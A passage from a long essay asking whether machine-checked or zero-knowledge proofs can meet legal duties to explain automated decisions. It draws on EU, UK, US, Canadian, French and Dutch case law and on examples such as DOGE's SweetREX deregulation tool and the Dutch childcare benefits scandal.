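Hicks (2022), in *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law*, links this problem to the power of software designers. A driver can break a speed limit and argue about it afterwards, but software often makes breaking a rule impossible, as when a login screen blocks anyone without the password. These rules are not guaranteed to agree with the law, so Hicks considers the ability to contest the rule itself an important part of accountability. Hicks also prefers tools that show how a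 system behaves to audits that only assure outsiders that it complies.

A proof can address part of this problem. Once somebody has thought of the £20, the council could prove that its secret rule ignores it. Aler Tubella and colleagues go further and want regulators to approve the formal norms beforehand, so that evidence of compliance would be enough to dismiss a complaint. That would settle many disputes quickly, but it would also dismiss complaints that the regulator had approved an unlawful norm.

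A program is even less able to test whether the rule is justified. Part of a lodger's rent may go on heating and hot water, and residents can reasonably disagree about whether the council should count that part as income. A proof that the council counted it consistently has no bearing on their disagreement.

### Who checks the checker?

The tiny error probabilities in cryptography apply to a protocol as written. Ms A's nephew ran a program, and a programming mistake can make a program accept certain false claims every time.

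In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof, written in Lean, of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, eventually produces 1. Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks every proof, accepted the disproof, as did an independent checker called nanoda, but the disproof was wrong. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to examine one part of certain definitions, so an ill-formed expression there could go undetected. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the bug report.

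Commentators disagree about what the case means for independent checking. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knows of no instance of a separate checker catching an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. DeMillo and Lipton blame blind spots that the checkers share. But de Moura, who gives a more detailed account, says that the kernel and nanoda had unrelated bugs, and that nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week before the kernel bug was reported. An up-to-date copy of nanoda should therefore have rejected the proof. A third checker, lean4lean, did share the kernel's bug, because its developers had copied that part of the design. Separate checkers therefore help to the extent that they are designed independently.

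Since October, Lean has come with con-leche, a checker that has been formally proved consistent. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) lists what users must still trust: the compiler, the supporting software, and the set theory that the consistency proof assumes. Breitner (2026), who created con-leche, recounts in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians used it to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis when the proof appeared in November. DeMillo and Lipton object that every checker rests on further software that someone has to trust. They are right, but the remaining doubt can still become very small.

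The risk of a flawed checker is smaller for Lean than for the council. Breitner counts 36 Lean checkers in a public collection, and many people look for flaws in them. The council's checker may well have one supplier and a handful of users, and a flaw in it would affect every claimant.

### Does a proof nobody can read justify belief?

Two papers from 1979 started the modern argument. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked the idea that formal proofs could make software trustworthy. They argued, in Kallel and El Louadi's summary, that a theorem becomes reliable because many people read, doubt, simplify, teach and use it. Formal proofs about programs are long, mechanical and unreadable, so nobody will do this with them, and they cannot become reliable in this way.

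The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that worked through well over a thousand cases. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it. Nobody could survey this one, he argued, so belief in the theorem rested partly on evidence that computers are reliable, as belief in a laboratory result rests on the instruments. He imagined Martian mathematicians who accept whatever their great genius Simon says, and asked how trusting a computer differs. He answered that people have good evidence that computers are reliable.

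Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveyability matters for checking a proof but isn't part of what makes it a proof, so the computer had only changed the method of checking. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in the same year that long hand calculations also rest on an empirical belief that the person calculating made no mistakes.

The classification of finite simple groups supports these replies. Its proof went through the social process for decades, and a faulty argument for a key theorem remained in print. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis can fairly answer that the theorem turned out to be true, so the experts had understood the subject better than the text showed. But it is still hard to argue that human reading is the only source of confidence, or always the best one. On the narrow question of whether a conclusion follows, a well-tested fixed checker now gives better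 reason to believe it than 15,000 pages that few people have read in full.

In 2026 DeMillo and Lipton put more weight on what a proof is for. They write that a machine-checked proof nobody can read transmits a single bit, verified or not verified, and gives a student no technique to use elsewhere. This objection holds even if every checker is perfect. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, who are experts in formal proof, have a related worry. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), they welcome large-scale machine checking but expect lasting damage if people rush it.

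DeMillo and Lipton propose a test for companies that announce theorems. The company should send someone to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society to explain one result, defend its definitions and take questions from the floor. Until it does, they argue, mathematicians have no duty to take notice. That is reasonable for mathematicians, because a theorem does nothing to anyone, so nobody is owed a justification. A reader who finds a proof useless can ignore it and work on something else. Ms A also received a single bit, a refusal, but she cannot ignore it because she still has to pay the rent.

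## Do legal rights to an explanation require one that people can read?

Several legal systems give people a right to an explanation when software refuses them something. Legislators mostly had letters and forms in mind when they wrote these rights, not cryptographic proofs. Whether a file like Ms A's would satisfy them depends on their wording and on how courts have read it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has given the fullest answer so far, in a dispute about a phone contract.

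### A ten-euro phone contract

The CJEU decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind its assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had.

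The company had told CK only her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that she could not understand from this how the company had predicted her behaviour. The ruling became final, but the company told her nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had already done enough. CK then went to Vienna's administrative court.

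That court found signs that the explanation was false as well as vague. The information CK had received showed very good credit standing, but the actual profiling had rated her unable to pay €10 a month. A court-appointed expert said the company should disclose the personal data it used, its formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether EU law entitled her to enough information for such a check. It reasoned that the right would otherwise be useless, because any company could send false information.

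### What the court required

The dispute turned on three provisions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law.

- Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Where the exception is contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.
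- Article 15(1)(h) entitles a person who asks to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision.
- Article 12 requires the organisation to provide this information in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form, in clear and plain language.

The GDPR uses the word "explanation" for these decisions only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and does not bind by itself. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi therefore argued in 2017 that the GDPR gave nobody a right to have a particular decision explained. The CJEU disagreed and found "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15, covering both how the mechanism works and the result it gave.

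The court reasoned that the main purpose of the information is to let a person use the Article 22 rights to give a point of view and to contest the decision (paragraph 55). People who cannot understand the reasons before they contest a decision do not get the full protection of those rights (paragraph 56). The court thus treated understanding as a means of contesting a decision, but one that the person affected must have. A council could not argue that Ms A needs no explanation because her nephew's software has already examined the decision for her.

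The court therefore held that the organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result (paragraph 58). Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough (paragraph 59). The organisation must meet the requirement even if its software is complex (paragraph 61). For a credit profile, a national court could accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different (paragraph 62). This is much the same as the counterfactual explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes the test as whether the person can understand which of their data the software used and how.

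The Vienna court expert's list would therefore not be enough on its own. It contains far more information than a short letter and might let a statistician reproduce CK's score, but most people could not use it to work out why the operator had turned them down.

### When one company scores and another decides

CK's phone operator refused the contract, but the demand for an explanation went to Dun & Bradstreet. An earlier judgment, *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, December 2023), had dealt with a case in which one company supplied the score and another acted on it. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and she asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

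The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender that made the decision did not know the logic behind the score, and SCHUFA, which did, denied making a decision.

This closes one gap, but another remains when an official or a bank clerk gives real thought to the score and often departs from it. The decision then does not rest solely on automated processing, so Article 15(1)(h) may not give the person a right to an explanation.

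### The judge may see what the claimant may not

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where access would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the interests have to be weighed in each case. A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much of it the person receives.

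So a judge may see a formula while CK sees a summary of it. A zero-knowledge proof could not replace this procedure, because the judgment requires the company to hand over the protected information itself. But a commitment published before Dun & Bradstreet scored CK would have stopped the company from writing a tidier formula for the judge afterwards.

The CJEU did not say how CK could confirm for herself that the company had followed the procedure it described, which was the question that worried the Vienna court most. An explanation must describe the procedure "actually applied", so a false one breaks the law, and the CJEU told the company to explain any difference between the score it had sent CK and the result of the actual profiling. CK can check whether the company has her data right, because another part of Article 15 entitles her to the data themselves, and Ms A would find the lodger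 this way.

### A letter for the claimant and a proof that it is true

A proof alone is therefore not enough, because the council's file is harder to understand than a formula, and a formula is already insufficient. Article 12 makes the organisation responsible for intelligibility, so the council cannot leave Ms A to ask an AI assistant to put the file into plain words. The GDPR also has wording for data that software can process. Article 20, which lets people move their data between companies, requires a "machine-readable format", but Article 15 contains no such phrase.

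A proof could still be useful by showing that a readable explanation is true. This is an inference from the judgment, because the court did not consider cryptographic proofs. Suppose Ms A's record shows £310 a week of her own and £60 from the lodger. The council could write to her:

"We refused your claim because we counted £370 a week, including £60 from a lodger. Without the lodger's payments, we would have granted it."

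Ms A would see the mistake at once. Let R be the secret rule that the council committed to in April, d her record, and d′ the same record without the lodger's payments. The letter then makes two claims that software can test:

R(d) = refuse

R(d′) = grant

A zero-knowledge proof can establish both claims without opening the commitment to R. Ms A reads the letter, and her nephew's checker confirms that the council did not make up the explanation. ExpProof, which proves that a bank ran its explanation method correctly, has a similar aim, but its list of influential features only approximates the model, whereas these two claims are exact.

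The combination has two weaknesses. First, the council chooses which change to mention, so it can say something true but useless, such as "we would have granted your claim if you had no income at all". Second, the letter reveals part of the rule. Anyone who knows that the rule is a simple income limit can now work out that the limit is at least £310 and below £370. If the council answered every question of this kind, ten well-chosen questions would be enough to find any limit between £0 and £999, because each answer halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A council that explains a simple rule generously therefore cannot keep it secret for long, and a court would still have to balance the interests.

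In CK's case, the proof would also have required the operator's cooperation. Dun & Bradstreet could have run a second, more favourable assessment, shown it only to CK, and proved that it had computed that one correctly. To expose this, the operator would have had to show which commitment it received with the score.

### The AI Act and the two omnibus laws

The EU's AI Act adds a second right, which covers some decisions that a person makes with the help of software. Article 86 lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from whoever used a high-risk AI system to reach a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to the systems listed in Annex III,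 such as those that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, except those used in critical infrastructure. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

A proof that a model produced a certain output would not explain the main elements of a decision, so on its own it would presumably fail to satisfy this right too. But the right might not apply to an EU council with software like Ms A's, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A page of arithmetic probably fits that description. The GDPR has no such exclusion.

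It is hard to say when the right applies. Under the original *Article 113*, most of the AI Act, including the right to an explanation, was to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July. For Annex III systems, it postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the main rules on high-risk AI, to 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter and does not appear in the new timetable. The law firm Steptoe notes that the omnibus leaves unchanged the dates of obligations it does not specifically address. On that reading, the right has applied since August.

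A bank that received a request in December 2026 would still have two good arguments for refusing it. First, the provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in the postponed part of Chapter III, so the bank could say that no such system is high-risk yet. Second, the European Union kept a transitional rule that applies the Act's high-risk regime to systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and users have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Both arguments rest on the text, and courts may reject them. It is clearer that the duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped to decide their case is also postponed, so for now a person might have a right to an explanation without anyone being obliged to tell them that such a system was used.

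The same omnibus shows that a law can require an account that both people and machines can read. Its new version of Article 77 lets bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documentation "in accessible language and machine-readable format". An equality body benefits from both because its staff can read the documentation and also search it by computer.

A separate Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would amend the GDPR itself but is not yet law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. This change concerns when an organisation may automate a decision, more than what it must tell the person afterwards. Member state governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seemed to resist the change. An early Council text appeared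 to remove it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks between the institutions can start only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, 2026). In mid-November, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) still described the changes as proposals. It reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that predicts they will weaken workers' rights. Uber drivers, for instance, have used requests for their data to defend their rights at work. The articles that the CJEU interpreted in CK's case still apply unchanged to a decision made in December 2026.

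### Credit notices and state rules in the United States

American and British rules also address the explanation to the person affected, but they differ in how much it must contain.

| Rule | Who receives the explanation | Required form | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The applicant for credit | A statement of the specific principal reasons for refusal | Long in force |
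| California's rules on automated decision-making technology | A consumer who asks a business | A plain-language explanation of the purpose, logic and outcome | Took effect on 1 January 2026; businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | A consumer who receives an adverse decision | A plain-language statement of reasons, the AI system's role, and the data and their sources | Start postponed to 30 June 2026, to allow time for a rewrite |
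| UK GDPR, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | The person whom the decision concerns | Information about the decision and, on request, its logic, in clear and plain language | New rules in force since 5 February 2026 |

The American credit notice is the oldest and shortest of these. A lender that refuses an application must generally notify the applicant within 30 days and either give its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, does not accept an explanation that says only that the applicant failed to meet the lender's internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. A certificate showing that a model was run correctly would give the applicant no more information than either of those statements.

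The official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender's stated reasons to describe factors it actually considered or scored, much as the CJEU asks for the procedure "actually applied". But the commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. An applicant may therefore learn that the problem was "length of employment" without learning how many more months would have been enough. The kind of explanation the CJEU suggested would give a European applicant that information.

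The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, stated in a 2022 circular that lenders may not use a model so complex that they cannot identify the specific reasons for a refusal. The circular is only guidance, which the agency can withdraw, but the statute itself requires lenders to give specific reasons. The agency's November 2025 proposal to amend Regulation B concerned how to establish discrimination and would not change the requirements for refusal notices.

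California's rules require businesses to explain more of the logic. They cover significant decisions on matters such as loans, housing, jobs and health care, where technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. On request, a business must give consumers enough information to understand how the technology processed their personal information to produce its output about them. The business may leave out trade secrets, and the rules do not require it to show them to a court or regulator first, as the CJEU does. A proof could therefore be more useful to a Californian, since it might be the only evidence about what the business withheld. The rules bind businesses, so they would not help someone refused by a council.

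Colorado's 2024 Act comes closest to what Ms A needs. A company would have to name the kinds of data behind an adverse decision and where they came from, let the consumer correct wrong data, and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The words "Household register, last updated in March" would have led Ms A to the lodger quickly. But the legislature postponed the Act from February to June 2026 to reconsider the text in its 2026 session. The 2024 version still shows well what a statute can require, but anyone with a case in Colorado in December 2026 would need to check what the legislature has since put in its place.

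### Ms A's own position

If Ms A's council is English, it falls under the UK GDPR, the version of the regulation that Britain kept after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles. The old article banned significant decisions with no human involvement, apart from the three exceptions, but the new ones generally permit them if the organisation provides safeguards. The limits are tighter where the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so Ms A's case would still fall under the rules if an official had just clicked "confirm" on a list of refusals.

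Under the new Article 22C, the council must give her information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The article does not explicitly require the information to include reasons. But she can still ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, which Article 12 requires the council to give in plain language. The judgment in CK's case does not bind British courts, but they may take it into account. If they follow it, a file that only a checker can read will not satisfy her request.

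The council would no doubt cite fraud as a reason to withhold information. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets it do so where disclosure would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime, and this might well cover the exact limits in its rule. The exemption seems unlikely to cover the fact that the council counted £60 a week from a lodger who had moved out.

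## Can a public body meet its duty to give reasons with machine-checked reasons?

Data protection law gives Ms A rights because a computer handled her claim. Most public bodies also have an older duty to give reasons, which applies whether a person or a machine made the decision. The reasons are for the claimant, but also for the judge who may have to decide whether the refusal was lawful. Whether a proof can replace the reasons depends largely on how judges use them.

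### Two American tests

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) requires American courts to set aside federal agency actions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court gave its best-known account of those words in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Department of Transportation had required new cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts, then revoked the rule before it took effect. Manufacturers planned to fit about 99% of new cars with automatic belts, most of which people could easily detach, so the department no longer expected the rule to save many lives. The Court sent the decision back because the department had not explained why, if detachable belts were the problem, it didn't require airbags instead.

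An agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation that rationally connects the facts it found to the choice it made. It fails if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, or offers an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is implausible.

The department could have written a formula to compare the costs and benefits of keeping the rule with those of revoking it, and filed a valid proof that the formula gave "revoke" for its data. But the formula would have left out a third option, airbags only, which was the subject of the Court's main complaint. A judge who reads an explanation can notice a missing option because she knows things about cars that are not in the document, whereas a fixed checker only compares the calculation with the formula.

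A proof comes closer to passing the State Farm test when an agency decides one case under a settled rule. A proof can establish more firmly than any letter that the council's rule produces a refusal for Ms A's record, which is a connection between facts and choice. But whether that connection is rational depends on the rule, which the judge can't see. A proof could also show that the rule ignores a forbidden factor, such as nationality.

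The other test, from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), is that a court must judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency itself relied on. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises American financial markets, had refused to let a company's managers exchange shares they had bought during its reorganisation for shares in the new company. It relied on earlier court decisions about managers' duties, but the Supreme Court found that those decisions did not justify the refusal. The Commission's lawyers then defended the refusal with its practical experience of reorganisations. The Court would not consider this because the Commission had not relied on that experience when it made the decision. The Commission later reached the same result with reasons drawn from its experience, and won in 1947.

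The same outcome was therefore unlawful with one set of reasons and lawful with another, so checking the outcome alone could not have settled the case. In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis quote the case law's requirement that the grounds be "clearly disclosed and adequately sustained".

Commitments would help enforce part of this. Lawyers defending a decision years later have an incentive to look for a better argument than the official had, but with commitments in place, the council's lawyers could not switch to a different rule or record unnoticed. The commitments fix the council's grounds without disclosing them, so the council would still have to show the judge the rule.

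### Applying a rule and choosing one

A second Supreme Court case from 1983, *Heckler v. Campbell*, shows where a proof could be most useful. Carmen Campbell, a hotel maid with a bad back, had applied for disability benefits. Officials assessed her physical capacity, age, education and work experience, then looked up the combination in a published table, which classed her as not disabled. An appeals court wanted them to name particular jobs she could do. The Supreme Court held that they didn't have to, because the agency had settled the general question of which jobs exist when it adopted the table by public rulemaking, and did not need to argue it again for every claimant. The agency still had to assess Campbell's abilities individually.

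A proof that an official looked up the right cell would be at least as good as a sentence saying so. The reason that cell contains "not disabled" is stated in words in the rulemaking record, where people could object to it. Ms A's council has the equivalent of the lookup but not of the rulemaking, because it never justified its rule in public.

Similarly, since 2017 Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority issue a fully automated decision only if another law permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment.

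A machine-checked proof is less useful when a decision is discretionary. Suppose Ms A also asks for a hardship payment, which the council may make whenever it thinks fit. Software could prove that an official opened her doctor's letter and that the fund still had money. It could not supply the reason for paying Mr B and refusing her, because no rule determines the answer. The council might write such a rule and prove that it applied it to every applicant without exception. In England that proof could be evidence that the council acted unlawfully, because courts there hold that a body with a discretion may adopt a policy but must stay willing to depart from it.

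Coglianese draws a related distinction in *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law* when he asks how an agency could justify using AI. If a tool performs a specific task many times, the agency can compare its results with real outcomes or with human decisions. If the tool does better than people, he thinks the agency may rely on it, and that deliberately refusing to would almost certainly be arbitrary. But the Environmental Protection Agency sets only one national air quality standard for each pollutant, so it has no track record by which to judge a tool that recommends one. When Coglianese asked ChatGPT about ozone, it recommended lowering the limit from 70 to 60 parts per billion. He argues that an administrator who cited only that answer would lose in court, because the agency must compare the consequences of different limits and explain its choice.

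He also argues that language models only predict likely words and do not assess consequences. That argument depends on what models can do, so it goes out of date quickly. The point about unique decisions would hold even for a much better model.

Orbea and Froude use the distinction to advise judges in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*. They recommend closer scrutiny where Congress left the agency wide room for value judgments, where AI drafted or analysed something of substance, and where rights or safety are at stake. A court would be less concerned about a model that found documents for an official applying a narrow statute.

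### The duty in Europe and Canada

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons for them. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights makes the duty to give reasons part of a right to good administration. Both provisions address the EU's own institutions, though the EU's Court of Justice has treated good administration as a general principle that national authorities must also respect when they apply EU law. Under the Court's long-standing case law, a statement of reasons must show the institution's reasoning clearly enough for the people concerned to know why it acted and for the Court to review the decision, but it need not mention every relevant fact. *Reasoned A(I)dministration* finds that this duty is a useful starting point when EU bodies rely on AI but leaves several questions open.

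The council's file would fail this standard on its own, because it shows that some reasoning took place but not what the reasoning was. The refusal followed the rule correctly, but that would not help, because EU courts treat inadequate reasons as a separate defect from an error in the reasons and can therefore annul a decision that might have been right.

German legislators considered coded decisions as early as the 1970s. The Administrative Procedure Act lets an automated decision use code symbols if the accompanying explanations make its content clear to the recipient. It also excuses authorities from giving reasons for automated decisions where the circumstances do not call for them. A legislature can therefore waive the duty to give reasons in routine cases, but that does not mean an unreadable file fulfills the duty.

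In *Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada put more weight on the person affected. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies who lived there under false names. An official cancelled his citizenship certificate under an exception to birthright citizenship for the children of foreign governments' representatives and employees. The Court found the decision unreasonable because the official had not dealt with strong indications that the exception applied only when the parents had diplomatic privileges. It held that "it is not enough for the outcome of a decision to be justifiable." Where the law requires reasons, the decision-maker must use them to justify the decision to the people it affects, and a court should not invent better ones.

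*Vavilov* also requires that reasons respond to the person's main arguments. This is a serious difficulty for the council's proof, because its designer fixed the statement to be proved before Ms A had said anything. Even if she had written in October that her lodger was gone, the file would have been the same.

France has the most direct rule. In decision 2018-765 DC, its Constitutional Council upheld a law that lets public bodies make individual decisions by algorithm alone, but only because of the law's safeguards. The body must tell people that it used an algorithm and, if they ask, explain its main features. It must not rely on the algorithm alone when deciding an administrative appeal. It also may not decide by algorithm alone if disclosing how the algorithm works would reveal certain protected secrets. These include some secrets connected with preventing offences, so a public body that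 hid how its algorithm works to prevent fraud would probably have to put an official in charge of the decision.

The Constitutional Council added that officials must keep enough control of the algorithm to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled their case. They therefore can't rely solely on an algorithm that rewrites its own rules unless they check and approve the changes. In 2022 the CJEU similarly ruled out self-learning systems for screening air passengers, partly because it might be impossible to find out why a program had flagged someone.

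### When a language model writes the reasons

A language model can produce any quantity of the readable reasons that these courts demand, but it is harder to say whether they are the agency's own reasons. That question was the main dispute in a 2026 symposium on AI and the APA held by *Notice & Comment*, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*.

Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency must think, not just publish text that looks like thinking. The APA allows an agency to make a rule only "after consideration of the relevant matter presented", and they doubt that a rubber stamp counts as consideration. They cite plans by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, that allowed 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-generated proposal to repeal a rule and 0.01 seconds for each public comment. An agency that relies on a language model would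 also have to explain how it chose and prompted the model and why it trusts the results. American courts already require this for agencies' mathematical models.

On this view, having a second model check the first one's draft against the evidence would not solve the problem. The check might help show that the draft was accurate, but the agency would have to defend its trust in both models, and no official would have considered the matter.

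Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, expect courts to ask fewer questions. They argue that the APA requires a final rule that deals with the evidence, the alternatives and the important comments. If the published text does so, a judge will probably not ask how the agency wrote it unless something else arouses suspicion. They still advise agencies to have a model set out several options, because an agency that adopts the only option offered has considered no alternatives.

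The two camps disagree about whether courts judge an agency's text or its thinking. *Chenery* seems to require some of both, because the text must state the agency's actual grounds for its decision. Ping applies this to AI in *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, arguing that a model's explanation must use the evidence accurately, be detailed enough for someone else to reproduce the result, and match the process that produced the decision. Developers often ask a model to write out its steps before it answers, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Ping doubts that this is good enough, because the written steps can be plausible without matching how the model reached its answer.

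The council's proof does well on that last requirement. It covers the same rule that produced the refusal, so the account cannot differ from the process. Anyone can read a language model's reasons, unlike the proof, but nothing guarantees that those reasons are the real ones.

### A tool for deleting regulations

In 2025, DOGE gave the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) a tool of this kind, called SweetREX. The campaign group Democracy Forward obtained documents that include its instructions, HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026). SweetREX lists each section of a regulation in a spreadsheet row and enters whether a statute requires that section. An employee then selects "agree", "disagree" or "exclude".

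Deletion is the default. An employee who wants to keep a section the tool found unnecessary should explain why in three or four sentences, while one sentence is enough to delete a section the tool would keep. Employees who agree with the tool's recommendation and rationale don't have to write anything. The tool drafts the proposed rule, groups the public's comments by similar arguments, and emails a final rule within minutes after staff choose which arguments to include. According to the slides, the tool will save more than 90% of staff time, and its "evidence-backed flags protect you in court".

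That assurance looks doubtful. In *State Farm*, which was about a repeal, the Court held that an agency needs a reasoned explanation to revoke a rule just as it does to make one. In the SweetREX procedure, people supply reasons mainly when they disagree with the software. Where they agree, the explanation in the published repeal may come only from the tool. The procedure's nine criteria also go beyond what statutes require. One is whether a rule's costs to private parties appear to outweigh its public benefits, the type of judgment that Orbea and Froude want scrutinized most closely.

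In the tool's defence, the slides state repeatedly that agency staff make all the decisions, and the procedure includes a review by lawyers. However, HUD may have had few lawyers to do that review. The Revolving Door Project's *DOGE* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that HUD's general counsel's office had lost 39% of its staff by June 2025. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* cites a source who said the documents do not show whether HUD wrote or repealed any rule with SweetREX, and the department's inventory of its AI systems does not list the tool.

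Another DOGE project did reach a court. In 2025 two DOGE employees chose which grants the National Endowment for the Humanities should cancel by giving ChatGPT short descriptions of them. In the prompt, which Techdirt reproduces, they asked whether each grant related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and requested an answer of under 120 characters. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) reports that the whole analysis of a study of the plastics industry's influence on city policy was "#DEI". The government ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million.

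In May 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled for the grant holders. McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, found that the terminations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection and that DOGE had no authority to make them. The plaintiffs had also called the terminations arbitrary under the APA, but she does not list this among her grounds, so her ruling does not decide between Ascher and Lewis and their critics. McMahon did hold that ChatGPT's classifications and rationales were "the Government's own" because DOGE had adopted them, so an agency that uses a model's reasons has to answer for them, at least when facing constitutional claims.

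### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Dutch tax authority had to answer for decisions that its own staff could not explain. Cofone recounts in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning* that for most of the 2010s the authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. The algorithm gave higher risk scores to families with certain characteristics, including dual nationality. Civil servants who reviewed the flagged claims received no information about why a family had a high score. The authority wrongly accused more than 26,000 families.

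Roger Derikx was one of the parents affected. The authorities told him to repay €68,000, repossessed his car and took 40% of his salary for years. He told EUobserver's *Computer says No* that nobody ever explained why he had to return the money. Dutch general administrative law already required sound reasons for formal decisions, and an automated decision can count as one, according to *Netherlands* (2026). The scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021.

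Cofone, a law professor, uses the case in a 2026 essay for the legal blog *Balkinization*. He argues that AI does not relieve courts and agencies of the duty to defend the reasoning behind their decisions, although it sometimes makes the duty harder to meet. Defending reasoning takes more than stating it, because the institution needs someone who can answer follow-up questions. The Dutch reviewers could not have answered even an initial question.

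Machine-checkable evidence could have helped here, depending on what the authority had to prove. A proof that each score came from the approved model would have passed for every family and explained nothing. But if the authority had been required to prove that the model ignored nationality, it could not have done so honestly, and its failure might have exposed the problem years earlier.

The algorithm only selected families for review. Much of the scandal's harm came afterwards, from an "all or nothing" reading of the law that no such proof would have addressed. A parent who could not account for a small part of the childcare costs had to repay the entire benefit. The tax authority applied this reading for years, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. A proof could have correctly shown that officials followed this reading in a particular case, even though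 they had no good reason to follow it at all.

### Human reasons are often boilerplate too

All this may seem to hold software to a standard that people don't meet. *The Algorithm and the Tribunal* (2026) sets out the objection that human adjudication is itself often opaque, symbolic and explained after the fact. Jones and Ünel describe something similar in American rulemaking, where agencies largely settle a rule before they invite comments, often pay contractors to read and summarise them, and then write the final text to survive a lawsuit.

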